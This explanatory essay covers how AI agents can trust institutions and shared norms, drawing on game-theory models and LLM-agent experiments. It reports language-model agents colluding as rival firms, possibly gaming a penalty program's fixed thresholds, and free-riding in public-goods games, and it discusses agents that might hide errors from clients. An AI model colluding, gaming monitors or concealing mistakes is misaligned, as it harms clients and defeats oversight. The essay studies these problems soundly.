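In Milgrom and colleagues' model, traders have a reason to consult the judge, but an agent could still prefer its own opinion of a partner. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) models when agents follow a public judgment instead of their private ones.

Agents in the model can help one another, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5. Under a rule called Stern Judging, an agent earns a good reputation by helping good agents and refusing bad ones, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Private opinions can undermine this rule. Suppose A misperceives something N did, thinks N is bad, and refuses to help N. C, which thinks N is good, now thinks A is bad and refuses to help A. The mistake has spread even though everyone follows the same rule. If all agents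 use one public record, they may still be wrong about N, but they won't punish each other over a disagreement.

The institution in the model is a panel of observers. A strict panel calls an agent good only if every member judges it good, while a tolerant panel needs only one member to do so. If each of two observers independently has a 0.9 chance of judging N good, a strict panel will call N good 81% of the time and a tolerant one 99%.

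The best kind of panel depends on how agents earn reputations. Strict panels produced the most cooperation under Stern Judging and under Simple Standing, which condemns only those who refuse to help a good agent. Tolerant panels did best under Scoring, which condemns every refusal, and Shunning, which condemns any dealings with a bad agent. Under these two rules, a single encounter with a bad partner can start a series of refusals, which tolerance helps limit. The best panel always had more than one member, though two were usually enough.

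Radzvilavicius and colleagues then put one agent that followed the panel into a population of 50 where the rest relied on their own opinions. Agents tended to copy others that did well. Under Stern Judging, following the panel was likely to spread if the panel was strict and agents judged others only from their own point of view. Under Scoring, it spread if the panel was tolerant and had at least two members. Following the panel often spread less if agents already considered how a situation had looked to the agent they were judging, because doing so removed many disagreements.

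Once everyone followed the panel, agents with private opinions usually couldn't displace it. An agent that disagreed with the public record would refuse to help someone whom others thought good, and lose its own good reputation, even if it was right. The panel's stability therefore comes more from agreement than from accuracy, so A shouldn't take a marketplace's popularity as strong evidence that its judgments are correct.

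### Language-model agents under institutions

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a language model play a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's project. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally among the group's members.

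In one group, agents could then spend 1 token to reward another agent with 1 token or to punish it by taking away 3. The other group had no sanctions.

If all seven agents join the same group, each token an agent contributes returns only 0.23 tokens to it. An agent that contributes nothing is therefore 15.4 tokens better off than if it had contributed all 20. Six punishment tokens would remove 18 and make this unprofitable, so each of the other agents would need to spend just one. But each would prefer the others to pay. The table compares some of the models with people in an earlier experiment by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues:

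| | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100.0% | 0.71 | 0% |
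| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperated less than the others. One o1-mini agent reasoned that in a group without sanctions, it would earn most by contributing nothing, which is correct for a selfish player. These models are old, and two of the reasoning models played only one run each, so the comparison may not hold for current models.

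The results also show why joining an institution is a poor measure of trust in it. The o3-mini agents always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only about half their tokens. The Llama agents contributed nearly everything with almost no punishment. They may have trusted the threat of punishment or been ready to cooperate anyway. An experimenter could test these two explanations by assigning agents to each group at random and comparing their contributions.

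Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues removed the choice and left enforcement to a program. Their agents ran two competing firms, each deciding how much of two products to make. Prices fell as output rose, so the firms could earn more if each specialised in one product and left the other to its rival. The agents couldn't talk to each other, but they could see past prices, quantities and profits.

The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, the agents pursued profit. In the second, their instructions also included a written ban on collusion. In the third, one program checked public market data for suspicious patterns, and another applied penalties from a published list. The penalties started with a warning for a first violation, rose to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and ended with suspension. Firms received a notice of their status every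 round and could reduce their penalties by competing again.

Each condition had 90 runs, divided among GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the three possible pairs of these models. The collusion score runs from 0 to 4:

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
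| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Enforcement reduced the average score for every model and pair. The written ban made little difference overall, and with GPT-5 Mini the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. A marketplace that publishes rules but doesn't enforce them may therefore deserve little more trust than one without rules.

The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so enforcement didn't work by threat alone. The deterrence condition helps explain why firms would test the rules. Suppose a firm earns $1,000 a round by colluding and $800 by competing. A 35% fine takes $350, so it deters collusion only if the chance of a fine is at least 57%. At the 100% rate, a 20% chance is enough. A first violation brings only a warning, so it costs the firm nothing.

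The measured drop in collusion may be larger than the real one. The program looked for specialisation and market concentration, and the collusion score measures the same two things. A firm could therefore learn to stay just below the program's limits, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds. The three conditions also don't separate the effect of the fines from that of the notices, which included advice on how to recover.

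### Who monitors the monitor?

An institution that keeps B honest may not be honest itself. In the Vickrey auction, the bidders have no reason to lie, but the auctioneer does. If A bids 10 and the second-highest bid is 7, the auctioneer can claim it was 9 and charge A 2 units too much. A can't tell, because the bids are secret.

One remedy is to let the participants verify the result. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a scheme that picks the auctioneer at random from the bidders and gives it a key for comparing the encrypted bids. The winner and the second-highest bidder can then check the outcome with their own keys. A later design splits the price calculation among the bidders, which also protects against collusion but takes a lot of computation when there are many bidders.

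The governance program in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment leaves a similar record. It publishes its rules before the market opens and adds every case and penalty to a log that nobody can edit. An outsider can use the log to check whether the program followed its rules, but not whether the rules catch everything they should.

Another remedy is to give the monitor something to lose. Radzvilavicius and colleagues suggest that agents could fund a panel through a tax and stop paying any member who takes bribes. If a member's income is I, the bribe is B and the chance of discovery is p, they say the member will refuse if (1 − p)B < I. This condition is too lenient. When p is 0, a member could take the bribe and keep its income, yet the formula has it refuse any bribe smaller than I. If discovery costs a member both the bribe and the income, the condition should be

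$$(1-p)B < pI$$

Suppose 50 agents pay 1 unit each to a panel of two, so each member receives 25. If the chance of discovery is 20%, the published condition suggests that a member would refuse any bribe below 31.25 units, but the corrected condition lowers that threshold to 6.25.

An auditor may itself need auditing, but A doesn't need an endless series of auditors, because each one helps less than the one before. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the marketplace isn't enforcing its rules, and an auditor would find and fix this 80% of the time. Adding the auditor raises A's trust in the marketplace from 0.90 to 0.98 and reduces A's average loss on each unchecked figure by 0.28 units. A second, independent auditor would reduce the loss by only another 0.06, and soon a further auditor would cost more than it saves. A second auditor that uses the same flawed test as the first would save nothing.

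A can also test the marketplace directly by checking ten figures, each from a different agent, against the filings. This works even if A never uses those agents again, because A is testing what they have in common. If all ten figures are right, A's trust in the marketplace rises from 0.90 to above 0.99. If three are wrong, it falls to about 0.30, and A should go back to checking every figure.

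## Can agents trust a culture or a set of shared norms?

Suppose A leaves the marketplace and gets its figures from a large population of agents with no common operator or rulebook. As in the earlier example, most of them flag any figure they are unsure of, and newcomers learn this from the agents already there. Flagging is part of the population's culture, meaning the norms, conventions and shared expectations that it passes on as its members change. Unlike the firm's name in Kreps's argument, a culture has no owner who would lose money by damaging it.

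A trusts a culture when it expects members it has never met to follow the culture's norms, and expects other members to respond when someone doesn't. This differs from trusting B to do a task, because a culture doesn't perform tasks.

Suppose each agent is sure of 70% of its figures and gets 98% of those right. It is unsure of the rest and gets half of them right. An unflagged figure is then 98% likely to be right if the agent flags its doubts, and 84% likely if it never flags anything. Agents that never flag also send more unflagged figures. Taking this into account, A can use a single unflagged figure from a stranger without checking it only if more than about 53% of agents follow the norm.

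A should worry if a whole table has no flags. An agent that follows the norm would be sure of all ten figures only about 3% of the time. So even if 80% of agents follow the norm, a table of ten figures with no flags probably comes from an agent that doesn't, and each figure has only about an 85% chance of being right.

### Habits, conventions and norms

A can see that agents flag figures, but it also needs to know why. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers a definition that helps in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society*. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it applies to a certain kind of situation and prefer to follow it on two conditions:

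- They believe that enough other members follow it. Bicchieri calls this an empirical expectation.
- They believe that enough other members expect them to follow it, which is a normative expectation. Some members also need to believe that others may punish them if they don't.

A norm can exist without anyone visibly following it. Bicchieri cites an anthropologist's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired their leaking roofs at night so that neighbours would not see them and offer help, which they would have had to repay. Similarly, an agent can avoid a norm of flagging doubtful companies by leaving them all out of its table, so that it has nothing to flag.

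Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on. Nobody gains by breaking a convention that everyone else follows. Members have to give something up to follow a social norm, as when an agent admits a doubt that makes its work look worse. Other regularities are only shared habits, such as brushing teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to.

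| | Why an agent does it | If it learned that others had stopped | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Its training or instructions | It would continue | Opening every message with a greeting |
| Convention | It wants to match the others | It would switch to whatever they now do | Writing dates with the year first |
| Social norm | Others do it and expect it to | It might stop | Flagging doubtful figures |

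Bicchieri argues that a norm changes how an agent ranks the outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A selfish agent most wants to cheat a partner that cooperates. An agent that follows a norm of cooperation ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, cheating a cooperator third and being cheated last. If these outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, the agent should cooperate when it expects more than half of its partners to do so.

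Trust in a norm can therefore collapse even when no member has become less able or less willing to follow it. A false rumour that most agents have stopped flagging figures could make them stop. A habit is safer in this respect, because it doesn't depend on what agents believe about each other. But if all the agents flag figures because they run on the same model, one update could end the habit everywhere, and nobody would object.

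### Punishment that spreads

Indirect reciprocity deters strangers from cheating only if agents hear about each other's conduct. But *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that a community can sometimes sustain cooperation even if each agent knows only what has happened to it.

In this arrangement, every agent cooperates until a partner cheats it, then cheats everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so a single defection spreads until nobody cooperates, and the prospect of this collapse deters agents from cheating first.

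The threat is weaker in a large population. Suppose agents meet a random partner in each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. The number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In a group of 1,000, a cheat can therefore exploit many partners before the punishment reaches it, and the discount factor δ has to be higher to deter it:

| Agents | Rounds until most defect | Minimum δ to deter a cheat | Chance of an accidental defection in each round |
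|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.79 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.93 | 9.5% |

The last column is calculated for agents that each defect by mistake once in 10,000 rounds. One mistake starts the same collapse as deliberate cheating, so the group of 1,000 would last only about ten rounds on average before the collapse began. A sound extraction agent might get 5 figures in 100 wrong. If its partners treated each error as a defection, most of the 1,000 agents would stop cooperating within four rounds.

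In 1994, the economist Glenn Ellison showed that cooperation can survive occasional mistakes. In one version, all the agents see the same random public signal, which lets them resume cooperating at the same time. He then showed that sufficiently patient agents don't need the signal. *Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* points out that Kandori's and many later models leave out noise. It finds that community enforcement with noise works efficiently for low-stakes relationships, such as networks for advice or job recommendations.

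If A loses 10 units from an error, it needs members of the culture to respond to the agent responsible rather than to whoever they meet next. So to trust the culture, A has to find out how members treat someone who breaks a norm.

### What harmless rules reveal

Serious violations may be too rare for a newcomer to learn much from them, and waiting for one can be harmful. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that a newcomer can learn from "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's welfare.

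Their example is the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, keep the arrows warm and carry far more than they need. On nine hunting trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. These practices are rules as well as habits, because the others mock the one man who makes longer arrows with brightly coloured feathers.

In the model, two group members, a potential victim and a bystander, meet a third party who may break a rule. Some members are punishers, who always punish violations when they are bystanders and lose a small amount in every encounter to signal that they would. The third party obeys if the bystander is a punisher and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the third party obeys and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim is unaffected. With both kinds of rule, members learn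 whether the bystander was a punisher.

Ignoring the cost of signalling, membership is worthwhile if more than half the members are punishers. Members don't know the proportion, so they estimate it with the beta formula. They can leave at any time, but an agent that leaves stops learning, so it never comes back.

Suppose 60% of members are punishers, but A has only a vague initial belief, with parameters of 1.2 and 0.8. If the first bystander isn't a punisher, A's estimate falls from 0.60 to 1.2/3, or 0.40, and A would leave if it looked only one encounter ahead. Because 40% of members aren't punishers, A would then have a 40% chance of abandoning a good group after one encounter. If A watches ten encounters under silly rules before deciding, the chance of this mistake is 17%.

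Let d be the share of encounters that fall under silly rules. These encounters come on top of the important ones and don't replace them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling is free, the value of knowing the true proportion of punishers in advance falls to zero as d approaches 1. They consider a member that stays for

$$\tau(d) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-d}}$$

encounters and then decides whether to leave. On average, √(1 − d) of these encounters are important. When d is 0.99, the member sees 10 encounters, of which 0.1 are important. When d is 0.9999, it sees 100, of which 0.01 are important. It can therefore learn almost everything about enforcement while risking almost nothing.

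Signalling isn't usually free, so they also simulated groups of 100 agents under three conditions:

| Punishers | What members believe at first | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Confident and correct | Groups shrink and collapse more often as signalling costs rise |
| 60% | Average correct, but very uncertain | Groups survive better if signalling is cheap |
| 40% | Too high and very uncertain | Groups collapse sooner if signalling is cheap |

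In the second case, about 75% of the groups with a d of 0.9 still existed at the end, with an average of 50 members. Groups collapsed faster in the third case, which is an advantage because members are worse off staying in a group that no longer enforces its important rules.

In the first case, when 60% of members are punishers, a member gains an average of 0.2 points as a potential victim under an important rule. It has that role half the time, so it gains an average of 0.1 points per important encounter. With a d of 0.9, one encounter in ten is important, so a punisher loses by staying if each signal deducts more than 0.01 points. This agrees with the simulations, in which groups with many silly rules quickly collapsed when each signal deducted 0.02 points.

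*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

For A, a rule to list companies alphabetically in every table might serve the same purpose. If other agents object when a newcomer gets the order wrong, they may also object to an invented figure. But this inference works only if the same agents enforce both rules for similar reasons. In the model they do, because a punisher punishes every violation. Language-model agents might correct a misordered table because the mistake is easy to see, but miss an invented figure because finding it requires opening the filing. And if a program rejects misordered tables, A learns nothing about the other agents.

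Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also raise but do not answer the question of what happens if many artificial agents join a human group and ignore its silly rules. People might then be less able to judge from those rules whether others still enforce the important ones.

### Can language models build a cooperative culture?

Older members of a culture have to pass its norms on to newcomers. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models could do this in a donor game. Twelve agents, all copies of one model, began with 10 units each. In every round, half of them could give units to a partner, who received twice as much. No two agents met more than once, but a donor could see what its partner had last given, what the recipient of that gift had given before, and so on for up to three steps.

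After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the game began again, for ten generations in total. In a second version, a donor could also spend units to take away twice as many from its partner. Each model had five runs of each version:

| Model | Resources over ten generations, without punishment | Encounters with punishment, when allowed | Effect of allowing punishment |
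|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose strongly in three runs | 0.06% | Higher resources |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Varied, with several rises and crashes | 14.29% | Much lower resources |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | 1.65% | Little change |

The same model could produce different cultures. In the three runs where Claude succeeded, the first generation gave away an average of 50% to 54% of its units. In the other two, it gave away 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a society may need a minimum of initial generosity, although five runs are too few to show what that minimum is. If they are right, A can't infer a population's culture from the model its members use.

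The strategies depended on more than a partner's last gift. When donors could see only one step back instead of three, Claude's cooperation increased less and Gemini's gains disappeared. The extra information may help donors recognise a justified refusal, but Vallinder and Hughes note that it might just give them a better idea of how generous the population is.

A rise in generosity doesn't prove that norms caused it. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The models might have drifted in these directions even if survival had been random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses this problem in a different setting by including a neutral condition with no selection.

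These models are now old, and later work with newer ones has used different games. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) studied strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini in three games where individual and group interests conflict. In its simulation of cultural evolution, users copied whichever agents earned the most. Large groups ended up mostly selfish in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in two of the games. The simulation left out brand loyalty and the cost of switching agents, which might slow the decline in cooperation in practice.

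Models' judgments of others may be improving. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) found that most model families were moving from Image Score, which condemns every refusal to help, towards a norm that supports more cooperation when reputations are public. But a model can judge others' refusals well and still refuse when it is the one asked to help.

### Conventions and how to overturn them

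A convention is easier to establish than a norm because nobody has to give anything up. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had populations of 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five encounters, and their instructions didn't mention a wider population.

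All four models settled on a single letter, three of them by about the fifteenth round. Populations of up to 200 also reached agreement.

Some letters won much more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. In a version with two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent without memories chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. By its third encounter, it chose M 56.3% of the time, because it responded differently to equivalent histories of Q and M. Further encounters reinforced the difference. Testing one agent alone would therefore not have shown A which convention a population would adopt.

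Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share of these agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% for Llama 3 (a single agent in the 48-agent experiment) to 67% for Llama 2, depending partly on which letter the population already used. An experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any of these agents.

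Suppose A's population understands "revenue" to mean revenue for the financial year. If a few persistent agents can change this to the calendar year, A may misread every table it receives, even though no agent has lied or made a mistake. A strong convention for one letter also gives A no reason to expect other agents to be honest when they could gain by lying. The naming game can't test this because its agents gain nothing by cheating.

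### Norms on a network of deployed agents

Moltbook is a social network where all the participants are AI agents. They post, comment and vote in communities organized by topic. Researchers who studied it in early 2026 disagree about whether its agents enforce norms.

In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classified 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt other agents to act. These posts drew a higher share of warnings than other posts, which Manik and Wang interpret as selective social regulation.

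Manik and Wang's method makes this hard to confirm. A post counted as giving instructions if it contained a word such as "run", "use" or "should", and a comment counted as enforcement if it contained a word such as "unsafe" or "risky". Posts about running software may simply attract more comments about risk. They also couldn't tell whether any agent followed the instructions or changed its behaviour after a warning.

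*MoltNet* (2026) looked for complaints about posts from an automated protocol. It found at least one complaint in 21 of the 30 communities that had received and discussed these posts, and in 30 of the 60 that had discussed them without receiving any. The paper takes this as evidence that agents uphold norms, even across communities. But one complaint is weak evidence that a whole community upholds a norm, and a difference between 70% and 50% in samples this small could be due to chance.

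A larger study, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of enforcement in 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Only 0.016% of comments had a downvote. About 3.3% of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms, and 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. Leaked passwords and instructions for attacks stayed online. An agent that never returns to its thread won't read the objections there, so they can't do much to change its conduct.

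Zerhoudi and colleagues trace much of what agents did to a checklist they downloaded from Moltbook every 30 minutes. Limits on posting changed behaviour immediately, but advice to upvote good posts had no effect until it became a step in the checklist. By Bicchieri's definition, this behaviour looks like habit, because the agents followed their instructions rather than acting on what they expected of one another. Most agents also kept no memory between sessions, which would make such expectations hard to form.

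The studies are compatible if agents sometimes object to bad conduct but rarely do anything more. A could test a population by having one agent openly break a suspected norm and seeing whether others object, stop working with it or do nothing. To find out whether members follow the norm out of habit or because others do, A could also show some of them evidence that most agents have stopped and see whether they continue.

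### Mixed groups of people and machines

People's trust in a population that includes machines may depend on what they think its norms are. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues examined this in five studies with 7,917 people (*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, 2023).

In the main game, a helper could share money equally with a beneficiary who had none. If the helper refused, a punisher could give up a quarter of their money to take away half of the helper's. A fourth player, the trustor, then saw what either the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to send that player in an investment game. Trustors were always people, but a simple bot could take any other role.

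Makovi and colleagues measured trust gain, the difference between what trustors sent to someone who shared or punished and what they sent to someone who didn't, as a percentage of the trustor's money:

| Action | Trust gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A person shares with a person | 54 |
| A bot shares with a person | 45 |
| A person shares with a bot | 36 |
| A person punishes someone who didn't share with a person | 21 |
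| A bot punishes someone who didn't share with a person | 19 |
| A person punishes someone who didn't share with a bot | 5 |

Bots that enforced the sharing norm gained about as much trust as people who did. But the norm was weaker when a bot was the beneficiary. People shared with bots 59% of the time, compared with 86% for other people. They punished a refusal to share with a bot 27% of the time, compared with 48% for a refusal to share with a person.

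In another study, trustors estimated how many participants thought that helpers should share. Those who perceived a stronger consensus rewarded sharing with more trust. Each additional 10 percentage points of perceived consensus was associated with a trust gain about 2.6 points larger, after adjusting for trustors' own views and what they thought helpers actually did. People generally underestimated the consensus.

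Telling trustors about the consensus had mixed effects. When earlier participants returned and learned that 93% of people thought helpers should share, the trust gain for bots that shared with people rose from 44 to 55 points, but the message had no clear effect on the gain for people who shared with bots. When the researchers instead compared separate groups, people who shared with bots gained 46 points with the message and 37 without it, but the message had no clear effect for bots. Both analyses left out participants who didn't believe the message.

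The participants were online workers, and these results concern people's trust, not trust between agents. The bots were much simpler than current agents. In a newer experiment, *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants paired with fair language-model agents expected more cooperation from other participants than people did in all-human pairs. Participants paired with selfish agents generally expected defection. People's expectations may therefore depend on how machines behave as well as on the fact that they are machines.

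### The radius of trust

A culture can also shape how its members treat strangers. In *Three forms of trust and their association*, Newton and Zmerli distinguish particular trust, in specific people or groups, from general trust, which extends to strangers and people who are socially different. Surveys measure general trust by asking whether "most people" can be trusted, but respondents may have different people in mind. The range of people they include is called the radius of trust.

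In *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?* (2011), Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared answers to the question of whether "most people" can be trusted with trust in specific groups. In 41 of 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant people outside the respondent's own groups. The radius of trust, meaning how wide a circle of people respondents had in mind, still varied considerably, so it is hard to compare countries by their answers to the question alone. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?*, a study of 29 European societies, also treats the level of trust and its radius as separate.

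Two agents can have the same average trust and behave differently. Suppose two-thirds of each agent's partners come from its own population. One agent trusts every partner at 0.8. The other trusts members of its population at 0.95 and outsiders at 0.5, which also averages 0.8. If both agents check any partner they trust below 0.9, the first checks everyone and the second checks only outsiders.

Yamagishi argued that close-knit groups can provide assurance without building general trust, because their members learn little about dealing with strangers. An agent that worked only inside one well-policed population would have the same problem. It wouldn't learn from that work which outsiders are reliable or how to find out.

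### When members cooperate against outsiders

Strong norms can be bad for people outside the group. Vallinder and Hughes warn that agents which learn to cooperate might also collude, for example when they represent competing firms. Bicchieri notes that many norms do harm and can last even if most members privately dislike them, because each member thinks the others approve.

Suppose the agents in A's population have a norm against reporting one another's errors to clients. B is right 85% of the time, and another agent reviews its work and finds 80% of the errors. If the reviewer reports the errors it finds, 97% of the final figures are right and A loses an average of 0.3 units per figure. If it doesn't, A loses an average of 1.5. The members could trust one another completely to follow the norm, but the more reliably they followed it, the more A would lose.

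A couldn't detect this by watching how members enforce harmless rules. If they always object to a badly ordered table, A learns that they enforce some of their norms, but not whether those norms protect clients, since a population might enforce silence just as strictly.

Agents can also show favouritism when they judge who deserves help. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* found that nearly all the models it tested judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, though the context of the interaction had a larger effect. If agents judge reputations this way, they could treat two strangers with the same record differently.

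A can look for these problems by making the same complaint as a member and as an outsider. It could send several agents a table with a known error, sometimes as a colleague and sometimes as a client, and compare how often they admit the mistake. If they admit it to colleagues 90% of the time but to clients only 30%, A should use the 30% rate when deciding whether to check work it buys from them.
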